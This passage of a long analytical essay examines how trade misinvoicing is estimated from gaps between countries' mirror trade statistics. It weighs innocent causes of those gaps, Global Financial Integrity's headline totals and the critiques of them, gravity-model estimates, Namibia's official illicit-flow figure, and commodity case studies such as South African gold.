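The gap is weighted because a large disagreement about quantity suggests a reporting error. But it also suggests a false quantity, so the formula suits false prices much better than false quantities. Suppose an exporter ships copper worth $1.0m and declares only part of it, at the correct price, while the importing country records all of it. If the exporter hides 10 percent, the gap is $100,000 and the weight is 0.9, so the weighted gap is $90,000. If it hides half, the weighted gap is $250,000. If it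 hides 90 percent, the gap is $900,000 but the weight is only 0.1, so the weighted gap is $90,000 again.

### Gaps without fraud

Nitsch regards freight as the most notable innocent cause of gaps. It was the largest such cause in trade between Australia and the European Union, whose figures differ by about 10 percent on average. The difference between CIF and FOB valuation alone raises the European import figures by about 9 percent. Data on freight costs are scarce, so researchers usually have to assume or estimate a margin. *Illicit Financial Flows and Trade Mispricing* (Cobham, Janský and Mareš, 2021) cites a World Bank range of 10 to 20 percent and a French trade database that puts the average at about 3 percent.

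The choice of freight margin can reverse the result. Suppose a machine worth $1.0m is honestly declared on arrival at $1.05m, including freight. The importer appears to have over-invoiced by about $19,000 if the assumed margin is 3 percent, but to have under-invoiced by $125,000 if it is 20 percent.

Timing creates gaps when goods leave in December and arrive in January. In Bhagwati's comparison, South Korea recorded more exports than its partners recorded imports. He attributed this at least partly to the very rapid growth of its exports, because each year's export figures included goods that its partners would count later. Delays matter most for large items that countries trade rarely, since a single cargo ship can create a large gap if the two countries record it in different years. When Nitsch examined the imports of the five largest importing nations from 2002 to 2006, ships and aircraft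 were among the products for which exporters reported far more than importers did.

Re-exports can lead countries to record different trading partners for the same goods. Suppose a Chinese firm sends $1.0m of toys to Rotterdam without knowing where the buyer will sell them, and the buyer sends them on to Poland. China records an export to the Netherlands, while Poland records an import from China. Such trade is growing, but the economist James Tybout told a workshop that while re-exports may have contributed to the discrepancies he and his coauthors studied, they did not explain why the total gap was growing (proceedings in National Academies, *Innovation, Global Value Chains, and Globalization Measurement*, 2022).

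A tanker carrying crude oil may leave port with papers for one country and unload in another because the cargo was sold to a new buyer while the tanker was at sea. In Nitsch's data, most cases where imports far exceeded the matching exports involved crude oil, which is also difficult to value.

Two customs services may also put the same product under different HS codes, for instance if one treats a clock radio as a clock and the other as a radio. Countries do not all use the same edition of the codes. Harvard Growth Lab's *When Numbers Diverge* names converting products between classification systems as one of two persistent problems in trade data.

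Some trade is confidential. A statistics office may move a transaction into a catch-all chapter so that nobody can identify the firm, and some countries leave out military goods. Switzerland did not report its gold trade by partner country from the early 1980s until 2012. A country that bought Swiss gold in those years would have recorded an import with no matching export. Global Financial Integrity has added Swiss customs data to fill this gap.

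Fraud can also cause a gap without false prices. In the European Union, some traders import goods free of value-added tax, sell them with the tax included and disappear without paying it. The exporting country records the shipment, but the importing country has no declaration of it. When the British statistics office corrected its trade figures for this fraud in 2003, it cut its estimates of economic growth in earlier years by up to 0.2 percentage points.

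Global Financial Integrity accepts that most of these problems exist and says that its adjustments lower its estimates, but it argues that the remaining gaps are too large for innocent causes to explain. Global Financial Integrity (2020) believed that "the vast majority" of the gaps indicated misinvoicing. The group's later *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Asia (2013–2022)* more cautiously calls the gaps risk indicators, useful for deciding what to investigate.

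To find out what the gaps consist of, Cobham and colleagues divided the total into seven parts: goods recorded under the wrong country, goods recorded under the wrong product, other unmatched trade, abnormal prices, freight and similar costs, tariffs, and a remainder. They estimated the goods recorded under the wrong product, for example, by measuring how much unmatched trade disappeared when they replaced six-digit product codes with broader four-digit ones. The remainder made up most of the total, while wrong countries and wrong products accounted for only a small share.

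A large unexplained gap is weak evidence for any particular explanation, even though this result seems to help Global Financial Integrity by showing that two popular innocent explanations account for little of it. The remainder could have any cause, including re-exports that the calculation failed to trace. Cobham and colleagues took its size as a sign of how imprecise trade reporting is, and they admitted that they had not isolated mispricing.

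### Frauds that cancel and errors that count twice

Over-declared and under-declared imports can offset each other in national totals, and comparing individual products reduces this problem without removing it. Suppose two Indonesian firms import alarm clocks from China. One pays $2.0m and declares $2.4m, to cut its taxable profit and build up money abroad. The other, which hides its sales from the tax office anyway, pays $3.0m and declares $2.6m to save duty. Leaving freight aside, both countries record $5.0m, so the gap is zero even though the firms have misdeclared $0.8m between them.

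An honest mistake about a product code can have the opposite effect. Suppose China correctly records exports of $3.0m of alarm clocks and $2.0m of wall clocks, all worth $10 each, and Indonesian customs enters 50,000 of the alarm clocks as wall clocks. Indonesia then shows $2.5m of each:

| Product | China's exports | Indonesia's imports | Gap | Weight | Weighted gap | Apparent fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
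| Alarm clocks | $3.0m | $2.5m | $0.5m | 0.83 | $0.42m | Import under-invoicing |
| Wall clocks | $2.0m | $2.5m | $0.5m | 0.80 | $0.40m | Import over-invoicing |

Nobody has misstated a price, and the total value of the clocks is correct. But recording $0.5m of goods under the wrong code has produced $1.0m of gaps, or $0.82m after weighting. Global Financial Integrity would count these gaps partly as illicit inflows and partly as illicit outflows.

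Mistakes about countries are also counted twice. If China also sells toys directly to the Netherlands and Poland, so that both pairs of records remain after matching, the $1.0m of toys that passed through Rotterdam makes China's exports to the Netherlands look over-invoiced and its exports to Poland look under-invoiced, each by $1.0m.

Researchers can use broader product categories to avoid counting some mistakes twice, but more of the real frauds then cancel each other out.

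### False records on both sides

A gap also does not show which country's record is wrong. Researchers have usually assumed that rich countries' records are correct, and Global Financial Integrity uses advanced economies' records as the benchmark for its estimates. Hong and Pak (2017), in *Estimating Trade Misinvoicing from Bilateral Trade Statistics*, call this assumption critical to the method and incorrect. They conclude that the resulting estimates could lead governments to adopt wrong policies, and they propose a method that does not use the partner country's records.

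The mirror method can overstate or understate how much an exporter has hidden. Suppose an African exporter sells goods worth $1.0m and declares them honestly, but the American importer declares $1.2m to reduce its taxable profit. The method finds $0.2m of export under-invoicing and treats it as capital flight from Africa, although the profit has left the United States. If instead the exporter declares the same goods at $0.8m to hide money abroad and the importer declares $0.9m to save some duty, the gap is only $0.1m, half of what the exporter has hidden.

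Other researchers have also found false records in rich countries. *Measuring illicit financial flows* (Paz, 2022) cites evidence of misinvoicing in trade between the United States and Switzerland. Cobham and colleagues cite a study by Kellenberg and Levinson that found misreporting in countries at every level of income.

Global Financial Integrity concedes that it is difficult to know which partner made a false declaration, and that traders in advanced economies misinvoice too. It still believes that much misinvoicing takes place in developing countries, where people have stronger reasons to move wealth into a safer currency. This is plausible, but the group's own data do little to support it. Between 2008 and 2017, Sub-Saharan Africa's gaps averaged about 20 percent of trade with other developing regions and nearly 18 percent of trade with advanced economies. The group infers that misinvoicing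 is about as common in both kinds of trade, but poor statistics everywhere would produce the same pattern.

### The gravity model

Paz, writing for the United Nations University's research institute UNU-WIDER, tried to do without the assumption that rich countries' records are correct. He estimated what each trade flow *should* have been worth using a gravity model, so called because trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. His data covered 173 reporting countries and 5,268 six-digit products from 2013 to 2016. For each product he fitted the equation

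*T* = exp(*a* + *c* + *δ* ln *D* + *X*) × *ε*.

*T* is the recorded trade between two countries in a year, and *D* is the distance between their capitals. The terms *a* and *c* account for everything about the exporter and the importer in that year, such as the size of their economies. *X* covers links between the two countries, including a shared border, language or colonial past, and *ε* is the error.

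Paz fitted the equation once to the exporting countries' FOB records and once to the importing countries' CIF records. Distance usually reduces trade in both, but CIF values should fall less steeply because they include freight, which rises with distance. He used the difference between the two values of *δ* to estimate freight and insurance for each product.

Paz calculated what exporters should have declared by subtracting estimated freight from the value that the import equation predicted. He calculated what importers should have declared by adding freight to the value that the export equation predicted. In each case, the estimate of misinvoicing is the declared value minus this "true" value. Paz can therefore estimate over- and under-invoicing separately for every country's exports and imports. He treats the estimates as upper bounds because they also include differences in quality, wrong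 product codes and goods that arrived in a different year.

On average, the results point towards capital flight from developing countries. Their imports appeared over-invoiced in 73 to 76 percent of cases, compared with 31 to 33 percent for developed countries. Their exports appeared over-invoiced in 41 to 42 percent of cases, compared with 56 to 59 percent for developed countries. The model treats all other cases as under-invoiced. Quality might explain the difference in exports, since rich countries may sell better versions of the same product, but Paz notes that a stronger taste for quality in rich countries would not explain the pattern in imports.

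The freight estimates are a serious weakness. For about a quarter of the products, the difference between the two values of *δ* has the wrong sign, implying that goods lose value in transit. By Paz's formula, with distance in kilometres, the median product gains 28 percent in value over the average distance of 8,400 km, while a product at the lower quartile loses 44 percent. The result also depends on the unit of distance, with the median margin falling from 28 percent to 6 percent if distance is measured in thousands of kilometres. When Paz repeated the exercise with 1,228 broader products, the estimates varied less, but more than a quarter still had the wrong sign.

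Some of the product results are also hard to believe. The model implies that the world's exports of memory chips in 2016 should have been worth $264bn, but exporters declared only $88bn. It seems more likely that a model built on distance and economic size is bad at predicting trade in chips, which only a few countries make, than that exporters hid two-thirds of the chips' value.

Hong and Pak's objection also partly applies to the model. Its "true" export values come from the importing countries' records, averaged across many countries. Averaging helps if false declarations are random. But if importers everywhere understate a heavily taxed product by 20 percent, the import equation will predict values 20 percent too low, and honest exporters will appear to over-invoice. Paz says his method deals with collusion between the two parties, but it requires false export and import declarations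 to be independent of each other, which they are not when two firms file the same false invoice.

### Gaps that follow incentives

Economists have had more success when they ask whether gaps vary with the incentive to cheat. Late shipments and wrong codes create many gaps, but there is no obvious reason for those gaps to be larger where the duty is higher.

Robert Baldwin compared the two countries' records for 62 products that the Philippines imported from the United States in 1967. Both countries' figures were FOB, so he did not have to estimate freight costs. Bhagwati reports that the under-valuation of imports rose sharply with the tariff, with a correlation of 0.48. This is good evidence of duty evasion, although tariffs accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the gaps between the two records.

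More recent work supports this approach. Javorcik and Narciso compared German exports to ten Eastern European countries with those countries' import records. According to Nitsch, they found that gaps responded more strongly to tariffs for products that vary in quality than for uniform goods. Customs officers find it harder to judge the prices of products that vary in quality. Berger and Nitsch found that gaps were larger when the exporting country was more corrupt. Nitsch also found that countries that under-recorded their exports to one large importer tended to under-record their exports to the others, with correlations of about 0.9 between importers. Indonesia, the Philippines and Equatorial Guinea did so consistently. Dishonest traders or a weak statistics office could produce this pattern, and the link with corruption is consistent with either.

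In 2018, Gara, Giammatteo and Tosti of the Bank of Italy used a regression to isolate the gaps in Italy's trade that ordinary causes do not explain. Cobham and colleagues describe the study as an application of mirror statistics to trade-based money laundering. The unexplained gaps give investigators a shorter list of countries and products to examine. These gaps may not reflect laundering, because the regression can remove only the causes for which it has data. For example, a gap created when a tanker changed course at sea could still remain.

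## Global totals built from mirror statistics, and the dispute over them

Global Financial Integrity adds up the value gaps for thousands of products and pairs of countries and publishes the sum as an estimate of trade misinvoicing. The totals run to trillions of dollars a year. The group's founder, Baker (2016), writes in *Magnitudes versus Methodologies?* that governments would not have adopted a goal on illicit financial flows without such figures. Several economists who know the same data think the totals reveal very little about how much misinvoicing there is.

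### The headline figures

Baker's own figure was $1tn for 2013. It covered 150 developing and emerging economies and counted only money going out. It included the balance-of-payments item "errors and omissions", which statisticians enter when a country's recorded payments and receipts don't match. For 2005 to 2014 the group counted both directions and gave a range, which Tomacruz reported as 14.1 to 24 percent of developing countries' trade in *Illicit financial flows in developing countries ‘persistently high’*.

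Global Financial Integrity's later totals include only value gaps, and the group usually gives a single figure. Its *New GFI Report Shows Trade Misinvoicing a Major Problem for Developing Countries* reported gaps of $8.7tn for 135 countries over the ten years to 2017. The best-known total comes from its *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in 134 Developing Countries 2009-2018*, which found gaps of $1.6tn in 2018 between those countries and all their trading partners. Trade with 36 advanced economies accounted for $835bn of this, including $305bn from China's trade with those economies.

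In 2026 Global Financial Integrity published regional reports for 2013 to 2022. Developing Asia's gaps rose from $824bn to $1.69tn over that period. *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in the Western Hemisphere (2013–2022)* (2026) found gaps of $473.2bn for Latin America and the Caribbean in 2022 and $3.64tn over the decade, with Mexico and Brazil accounting for more than half. For Sub-Saharan Africa, a University of Washington summary gives $152.9bn in 2022 and an average of about $113bn a year. *Trade-related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Europe (2013–2022)* (2026) found that the region's gaps almost doubled and Turkey and Poland each had more than $1tn over the decade.

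The largest figure so far appeared in the press in September 2026. According to Diario Sabemos' *El fraude en la facturación comercial crece un 80% en una década* (2026), the group found that the gap between developing countries and all their partners had grown by more than 80 percent since 2013, to $3.2tn a year. This figure fits the regional reports if it refers to 2022, when the gaps for Asia, Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa totalled $2.3tn. That would leave $0.9tn for developing Europe, the Middle East and North Africa.

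| Year or period | Countries | Partners | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 150 developing and emerging | All | $1tn | Outflows, including errors and omissions |
| 2008–2017 | 135 developing | 36 advanced | $8.7tn | Value gaps |
| 2018 | 134 developing | 36 advanced | $835bn | Value gaps |
| 2018 | 134 developing | All | $1.6tn | Value gaps |
| 2022 | Developing Asia | All | $1.69tn | Value gaps |
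| 2022 | Latin America and the Caribbean | All | $473bn | Value gaps |
| 2022 | Sub-Saharan Africa | All | $153bn | Value gaps |
| 2022 (press report) | All developing regions | All | $3.2tn | Value gaps |

The figures in this table do not form a consistent series, because the group must have changed its data or its method between the two sets of reports. The regional reports also cover 2018, and their figures for that year are much higher than the old ones. Asia had gaps of at least $1.05tn in 2018 and Latin America close to $390bn, while Turkey and Poland together averaged more than $200bn a year. These add up to about $1.6tn, which already matches the old 2018 total without the rest of developing Europe, Africa or the Middle East. Much of the apparent doubling, from $1.6tn in 2018 to $3.2tn in 2022, therefore comes from the change in data or method.

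Some of the figures are wrong. The report on Latin America puts the region's gaps with advanced economies at about $210bn over the decade. On the same page it gives more than $100bn for Peru, nearly $100bn for Chile and more than $90bn for Argentina, which together exceed the regional total, and it ranks Mexico and Brazil far above all three.

### Growth in the gap and growth in trade

The total can grow even if traders cheat no more than before, because it equals the value of trade multiplied by the average gap as a share of trade. If trade grows by 50 percent and the share rises from 20 to 24 percent, the total grows by 80 percent, and most of that increase comes from the growth in trade. Higher prices can also raise the total. If the price of oil doubles, a 5 percent disagreement about the value of a tanker's cargo doubles in dollars. Global Financial Integrity attributes the near doubling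 in developing Europe to the expansion of trade and thinks energy prices probably contributed to the 2022 record.

Measuring whether misinvoicing has become more common requires its share of trade for each year, but the regional reports emphasise ten-year averages of 20.3 percent for Asia, 20.6 percent for Latin America and 23 percent for developing Europe. The yearly totals for Asia still allow a rough test, because China accounts for more than half of them and its trade is well known. China's combined exports and imports of goods rose by about half, from about $4.2tn in 2013 to $6.3tn in 2022. Asia's gaps roughly doubled over the same years, so they grew faster than trade.

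Nearly all of that difference seems to have arisen in a single year. Asia's gaps rose by almost a third, from about $800bn in 2014 to at least $1.05tn in 2015, although the dollar value of world trade in goods fell by more than a tenth in 2015. From 2015 to 2022 the gaps grew by at most about 60 percent, and China's trade grew by about the same percentage.

The jump in 2015 has two possible explanations. China devalued its currency that August and a great deal of capital left the country, so some of the jump may well reflect real over-invoicing of imports and under-invoicing of exports. It could also come from better records. The group discards every trade that only one country reported, so the total rises when more trades can be matched, even if nobody's behaviour has changed. The total alone can't show which explanation is right, but under either one, the figures don't show fraud growing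 steadily over the decade.

Global Financial Integrity puts China's gaps at $6.96tn over the decade, or 24.9 percent of its total trade. These figures imply trade of about $2.8tn a year, but Chinese customs recorded an average of more than $4tn. The percentage presumably refers only to the trade that survived the group's filters. The gap would be about 15 percent of all China's trade.

### What the total adds up

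The 2026 report on developing Europe treats every value gap as a positive number, whichever country reported more, so supposed inflows increase the total as much as supposed outflows do.

In the group's figures for Indonesia in 2016, the two forms of misinvoicing that it classes as outflows come to $16.7bn, and the two that it classes as inflows come to $21.8bn. Adding them gives a total gap of $38.5bn. But if every gap were fraud, subtracting the outflows from the inflows would give Indonesia a net gain of $5.1bn.

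One of Global Financial Integrity's own examples shows the same problem with a single product. Suppose Ecuador reports exporting $400m of bananas to the United States, and the United States reports importing only $375m. The group counts a $25m gap in Ecuador's trade, but it is hard to see how Ecuador is $25m poorer. If American importers understated the price, any unpaid duty was owed to the American treasury. If Ecuadorean exporters overstated it, perhaps to claim a tax rebate, then on paper the money flowed into Ecuador.

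Some gaps probably enter the totals twice. When Thailand and China report different values for a shipment, the difference counts toward both countries' gaps with their partners. A regional total should include it only once. The ten largest country totals in the Asian report add up to about $11.7tn, and the region's yearly figures to between $11.3tn and $12.4tn, as one would expect if the group had simply added the countries together. A discrepancy between China's and Brazil's figures would likewise appear in two regional reports.

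Adding gaps without regard to sign also guarantees a large total even if every trader is honest. Suppose the two countries' records of each product differ only by random error, upwards as often as downwards. In a net total the errors would mostly cancel. In a sum of absolute gaps they never do. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of *σ*, the average absolute gap is

*σ*√(2/π) ≈ 0.8*σ*.

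Errors with a standard deviation of 25 percent of trade would then produce gaps of 20 percent of trade, about the level that the group finds in Asia and Latin America. The group's quantity weights would shrink such gaps somewhat, so the errors would have to be larger. But each record covers one product traded between two countries in one year, and a late shipment or a wrong code can easily change it by a quarter. The size of the gaps alone is therefore no evidence of fraud, though this calculation doesn't prove that they are errors.

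Even when a gap comes from fraud, its size differs from the tax lost. The importer that declared $1.2m for its $1.0m machine faces a duty of 10 percent and a profits tax of 25 percent. It pays $20,000 more in duty than an honest importer would, but saves $55,000 in profits tax over the life of the machine. The treasury therefore loses $35,000 on a gap of $200,000.

Global Financial Integrity has made a similar adjustment itself. Its *Trade Integrity* (2024) estimates that governments of developing countries lose revenue equal to about 18 percent of the misinvoiced total. It adds that the whole amount is "frequently lost to the national economy". That can be true of money that an importer hides abroad, but not of an under-invoiced import, because the goods arrive and someone in the country uses them.

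Lost public revenue as a share of the amount misinvoiced also varies a lot between countries. allAfrica carries figures for 2024 from the British anti-poverty organisation Results UK, which put misinvoicing at $229.8bn in India and $19bn in Nigeria. The estimated revenue loss is $41bn for India, about 18 percent of the amount misinvoiced, and $1.4bn for Nigeria, about 7 percent.

### From "value gap" to "loss"

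Most people learn of these totals from the news, which tends to blur the distinction between a gap and a loss. For example, the group's report on Africa put Ghana's cumulative value gap at $54.1bn for 2013 to 2022. Daily Guide Network's *$54bn Lost To Trade-Related Illicit Flows* reported that Ghana had lost that amount, although it also explained the comparison of trade records and said that nearly 28 percent of Ghana's trade "may be" misinvoiced, mispriced or unaccounted for. My Republic Online dropped most of the caution and described a "financial haemorrhage".

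Neither outlet had a basis for calling the $54.1bn a loss. The figure mixes both directions, includes any honest discrepancies the filters missed, and counts false declarations by Ghana's partners as well as by its own traders. If all of it were fraud and the group's average of 18 percent applied to Ghana, the lost revenue would be a little under $10bn over ten years.

Other countries' newspapers made the same change. allAfrica opened a report by saying that Nigeria had lost $77.7bn, then described the study as one of trade-related value gaps. Endale (2026), in *Think Tank Spotlights Scope of Ethiopia’s Massive Misinvoicing Problem*, described Ethiopia's gap as nearly $25bn of lost "potential revenue", which counts the whole gap as unpaid tax. Bangla Mirror News' *Bangladesh loses $68b in 10 yrs thru money laundering* (2026) described Bangladesh's gap as money "illicitly transferred out"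 of the country. The same article treated Asia's total for 2022 as alarming but gave it as $169bn, a tenth of the published figure.

Journalists who described these gaps as losses were partly following their sources. Although the Asian report is cautious about risk indicators, it describes a "hemorrhage of capital" and states that for every $4 of goods the Philippines traded, more than $1 never properly entered the official financial system. The report on Latin America calls its $473.2bn "illicit trade outflows", which contradicts its own method. Global Financial Integrity's *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in Africa, 2013-2022* introduces the African figures as vast sums "illicitly drained" from the continent. In RUSI's *Illicit finance hidden in trade numbers fed $9tn loss for developing nations*, Global Financial Integrity economist Rick Rowden says that each value gap represents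 a loss of revenue for each country.

### The critics' case

Volker Nitsch, who has written the most detailed criticism of the group's earlier totals, objected that they were one-sided. The group assumed that the rich country's record was right, attributed the whole difference to false invoices in the developing country, and counted only gaps that suggested an outflow. It counted gaps in the other direction as zero, so they could not offset errors. If errors in the data show a false outflow of $10m for one product and a false inflow of $10m for another, the group would count a $10m outflow for the country, although the two errors cancel out.

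He also criticised how the group scaled up its results. For many countries it measured gaps only in trade with advanced economies, then enlarged them in proportion to the country's remaining trade. If half of a country's trade was with advanced economies, a gap of $1bn became $2bn, and any error in the measurement doubled too. The method assumes that trade with neighbours is misinvoiced to the same extent and in the same direction as trade with Germany or Japan. There was little evidence for this assumption.

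The newer totals avoid part of this criticism because the group now compares records with all partners directly and reports gaps in both directions. But replacing the one-sided rule with a sum of all gaps has made the total harder to interpret, because the sum doesn't represent money leaving a country, which the old figure was meant to measure. Nitsch's objection to inferring a motive from a gap, which Madagascar's fertiliser illustrates, applies fully to the new total.

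Maya Forstater mainly objects that the estimates depend too heavily on method and on gaps in the data. Her best example is India. The group had counted gold from Switzerland as illicit because Swiss statistics had not shown where it went. After the gold was found in official records, the estimate for India fell by 85 percent.

An error in one commodity from one supplier had therefore produced most of the estimate for one of the world's largest economies. Nobody knows how many similar omissions remain in the records of smaller countries, which fewer people check. Later estimates for India also vary widely. The group's 2018 figure for India's trade with advanced economies was $38.9bn. Its average for India's trade with all partners from 2013 to 2022 is about $106bn a year, and the Results UK figure for 2024 is more than twice that. Different partners and years explain some of the spread, but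 the estimates still don't establish the size of India's problem.

In a 2016 review for UNU-WIDER of methods for measuring capital flight, Niels Johannesen and Jukka Pirttilä also warn against treating trade discrepancies as a measure of illicit money, because many other things produce them. Matthew Collin gives the same warning in a later review of the evidence on illicit flows. Their warning is compatible with the studies in which gaps rise with tariffs or corruption, because those studies rely on differences between gaps, while a total adds up the full size of the gaps, including the parts that have innocent causes.

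### Baker's reply

Baker answered the critics in October 2016. He conceded that exact figures for hidden flows will never exist and defended the group's choices one at a time, some more convincingly than others.

On freight, he wrote that the group had tried margins of 5 and 15 percent in place of its usual 10 and found no material effect on the total. He gave no figures. For a total that adds gaps in both directions, such stability is easy to obtain and means little. Suppose a country imports two products, and its partner records exports of $1.0m for each. The country's own records, including freight, show $1.2m for the first and $0.9m for the second:

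| Freight margin | Apparent over-invoicing | Apparent under-invoicing | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $143,000 | $143,000 | $286,000 |
| 15 percent | $43,000 | $217,000 | $261,000 |

The total falls by less than a tenth, but the two frauds look equally large at a margin of 5 percent, and at 15 percent one is five times the size of the other. A government deciding whether to worry about capital flight or unpaid duty would therefore get a different answer at each margin. The older totals counted only outflows, so a higher margin should have reduced every gap in them. This makes the claim that the margin hardly mattered more surprising.

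The group had also changed its method twice in response to criticism, by narrowing its balance-of-payments measure and by using Hong Kong's re-export data. Baker reported that neither change made much difference to the global total. The group was willing to correct itself, but a stable total doesn't make its country estimates reliable. A correction can transform the estimate for a single country, as it did for India, and errors at that level matter because governments make policy for individual countries.

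Baker's strongest answer concerns netting. Critics had suggested subtracting inflows from outflows, and he replied that "there is no concept of net crime". An importer that evades duty and an exporter that hides dollars have each broken the law, and the second offence doesn't cancel the first. That reasoning is right for a customs service or a tax office, because a gross total measures how much false invoicing takes place, provided the gaps really are false invoices. But Baker also wanted the gross total to measure how much wealth a country has lost, which requires a net figure, since the same paper describes illicit flows as resources moving permanently into Western coffers.

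He pointed out that every economic statistic, including GDP, contains errors. But this comparison does not account for how the value gap is calculated. The gap is the difference between two large numbers that should be nearly equal, so small errors in each become large errors in the result. If two countries record the same $100m of trade and each record is typically wrong by $5m, their average is still a good estimate of the trade, but the difference between them will typically be about $7m, all of it error.

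If the gaps mostly reflected fraud, one would expect them to be larger where misinvoicing is more profitable, but several of the group's country figures don't fit that pattern. Poland is in the European Union, so its trade with Germany bears no customs duty, and it has no exchange controls to evade. Yet its gaps with advanced economies are 26.3 percent of trade, compared with 21.3 percent for India, which has both tariffs and capital controls. Argentina had strict currency controls for much of the decade, but its gaps with all partners are slightly smaller than Brazil's as a share of trade.

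Global Financial Integrity notes that the gaps for the countries of developing Europe cluster between 23 and 26 percent and suggests that this may reflect "broader structural vulnerabilities" in monitoring trade. That may be right, since value-added tax fraud could account for some of Poland's gap and weak customs services share some problems everywhere. But similar errors in these countries' statistics would also produce similar percentages, even if Polish firms cheated no more than Indian ones.

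Baker is right that mirror statistics miss a good deal, including same-invoice faking, services and smuggled cash. The group concludes that its totals are therefore conservative, and the report on Latin America calls them likely lower bounds. That follows only if the totals contain nothing but fraud. If they also include some honest trade, they could be too low or too high.

Finally, Baker asked which policies would change if a perfect estimate put illicit inflows and outflows at a combined $1tn, $2tn or $3tn, and answered "None." This is a fair argument for doing *something*, since even $1tn is a very large problem. But it assumes that the total is at least $1tn, which is the point in dispute. If most of the gaps are errors, as most of India's were, the true figure could be far lower.

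The composition of misinvoicing matters even if its total size does not. A country whose importers mainly evade duty might cut its tariffs or inspect more cargo, but one whose exporters mainly hide dollars might do better to devalue, and lower tariffs could make its problem worse. A finance minister deciding how many customs officers to hire would also need to know whether they might recover 1 percent of revenue or 20. Baker himself recommends using data on individual products to target inspections. That seems a better use of the trade gaps than adding them into a world total, because an inspector can open the container and check whether the suspicion was right.

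### Indicator 16.4.1 and Namibia's estimate

In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, governments repeated their commitment to reduce illicit financial flows (United Nations, 2025). Progress is measured by indicator 16.4.1, the total value of inward and outward illicit financial flows in current dollars. Unlike Global Financial Integrity's totals, the series listed by UNCTAD distinguish inward from outward flows. National agencies make the estimates with help from UN bodies, and can use customs and tax files that outside researchers never see.

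Namibia's finance ministry released the country's first comprehensive assessment of illicit flows in 2026, and the cabinet approved it for submission to the United Nations Statistics Division, according to allAfrica's *Namibia*. A working group of 14 agencies, chaired by the central bank and assisted by UNCTAD, estimated these flows at about N$16.7bn a year (roughly US$1bn), or 9 percent of GDP. The estimate includes tax evasion, corruption and the proceeds of crime as well as misinvoicing.

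Namibia's official figure is a share of GDP, while Global Financial Integrity reports shares of trade, so the two can be compared only roughly. In a country whose trade in goods is about as large as its GDP, gaps at the group's usual rate of a fifth of trade would equal 20 percent of GDP. That is more than twice Namibia's figure, which is supposed to include every kind of illicit flow. The official estimate is therefore probably well below what the group's method would give. Governments have reasons to prefer low estimates, but even this one was unflattering.

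The press treated the official figure the same way it treats the group's. The article opens by saying that a loophole is causing Namibia to "lose" N$16.7bn a year, but it later lists underpricing imports, which brings value into the country, among the practices involved. The assessment estimates uncollected tax revenue separately from the flow, at about N$2.7bn over the assessment period. That is 16 percent of one year's flow, or a smaller share of the total flow if the period was longer than a year.

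The authorities have recovered even less. They collected more than N$28m in taxes in 2025, about 1 percent of the N$2.7bn, and more than N$45m from a single investigation in 2026. These sums are a poor guide to the total because even an honest audit office catches only some offenders, but unlike the total, they come from investigated cases.

Namibia plans to cut illicit flows from 9 to 5 percent of GDP by 2030. It can tell whether it has succeeded only if it keeps the method and data coverage fixed. A revision like India's would lower the estimate from 9 percent to less than 1.5 percent, far below the target, even if misinvoicing had not fallen.

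## Commodity studies: gold, copper and other exports under dispute

Metals and oil seem to be the best goods for testing mirror statistics. A national total mixes thousands of products, many with no published price, but copper made up two-thirds of Zambia's exports between 1995 and 2014, and oil and gas made up more than nine-tenths of Nigeria's. A few large companies export most of these goods, and exchanges publish a price for copper every working day. If a billion dollars of copper is missing from one country's records, a researcher has few places to look for it.

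The drawback is that one misunderstanding about one product can produce the whole result.

### The 2016 United Nations study

In a study for UNCTAD, Ndikumana (2016), in *Trade Misinvoicing in Primary Commodities in Developing Countries*, examined copper from Chile and Zambia, oil from Nigeria, cocoa from Côte d'Ivoire, and gold, iron ore, silver and platinum from South Africa. For each product, partner and year he calculated

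*D* = *M* − 1.1*X*,

where *X* is the export value that the producing country recorded and *M* is the import value that its partner recorded. The 1.1 allows 10 percent for freight and insurance. He read a positive *D* as export under-invoicing and a negative *D* as over-invoicing, then added up the years in 2014 dollars.

| Exports | Result with all partners | Largest gap with one partner |
|---|---|---|
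| Chile, copper, 1990–2014 | $44.4bn over-invoiced | Netherlands, $16.1bn over |
| Zambia, copper, 1995–2014 | $17.3bn over-invoiced | Switzerland, $31.8bn over |
| Nigeria, oil, 1996–2014 | $89.7bn over-invoiced | United States, $69.8bn under |
| South Africa, gold, 2000–2014 | $78.2bn under-invoiced | India, $40.0bn under |
| South Africa, silver and platinum, 2000–2014 | $24.0bn under-invoiced | China, $13.9bn under |
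| South Africa, iron ore, 2000–2014 | $0.6bn under-invoiced | China, $3.0bn under |

The database also listed weights, so he could have calculated a price per tonne and compared it with the world price. He used only total values, and so lost one of the main advantages of studying commodities.

The result for Nigeria's oil exports depends on which trading partners are counted. Ndikumana concluded that under-invoicing dominated, which suggested capital flight. That holds for Nigeria's 17 main partners, with net under-invoicing of $6.2bn, but his own figures for all partners show net over-invoicing of $89.7bn.

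He was especially puzzled by the Netherlands. Chile, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and South Africa all recorded sending far more goods there than the Dutch recorded receiving, and he wrote that the goods apparently never docked. Overall, Germany recorded receiving more from these countries than they recorded sending. Across Chilean copper, Ivorian cocoa, Nigerian oil and South African iron ore, the gaps total $43bn of over-invoicing for the Netherlands and $38bn of under-invoicing for Germany.

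Much of this cargo probably went through Rotterdam to Germany, with exporters naming the Netherlands as the destination. Östensson (2018), in *Misinvoicing in mineral trade*, notes that barges carry iron ore from Rotterdam to Germany, and that Germany's recorded imports of South African ore tended to rise when Dutch imports fell. Transit to Germany can't explain the whole Dutch copper gap, since Germany's gap is only about three-fifths as large.

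### How South Africa recorded its gold

The most controversial claim in Ndikumana's study was that virtually all of South Africa's gold left the country unreported, through "pure smuggling". The study based this on Comtrade, the United Nations trade database, in which South Africa reported gold exports of $34.5bn from 2000 to 2014, while its trading partners reported imports of $116.2bn.

His main evidence was that the gap rose and fell almost exactly with the partners' imports. But this happens whenever the exporting country's figure is close to zero, because *M* − 1.1*X* is then almost equal to *M*. It would happen whether smugglers hid the gold or officials entered it under another heading.

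Until 2010 South Africa classed most of its gold exports as monetary gold, a category meant for gold that central banks hold as reserves. Comtrade didn't include South Africa's monetary gold. Many importing countries classed the same gold as non-monetary, so Comtrade recorded the imports but not the exports. After 2010 South Africa reported nearly all its gold as non-monetary but gave no destination for most of it, so comparisons with individual trading partners still left it out.

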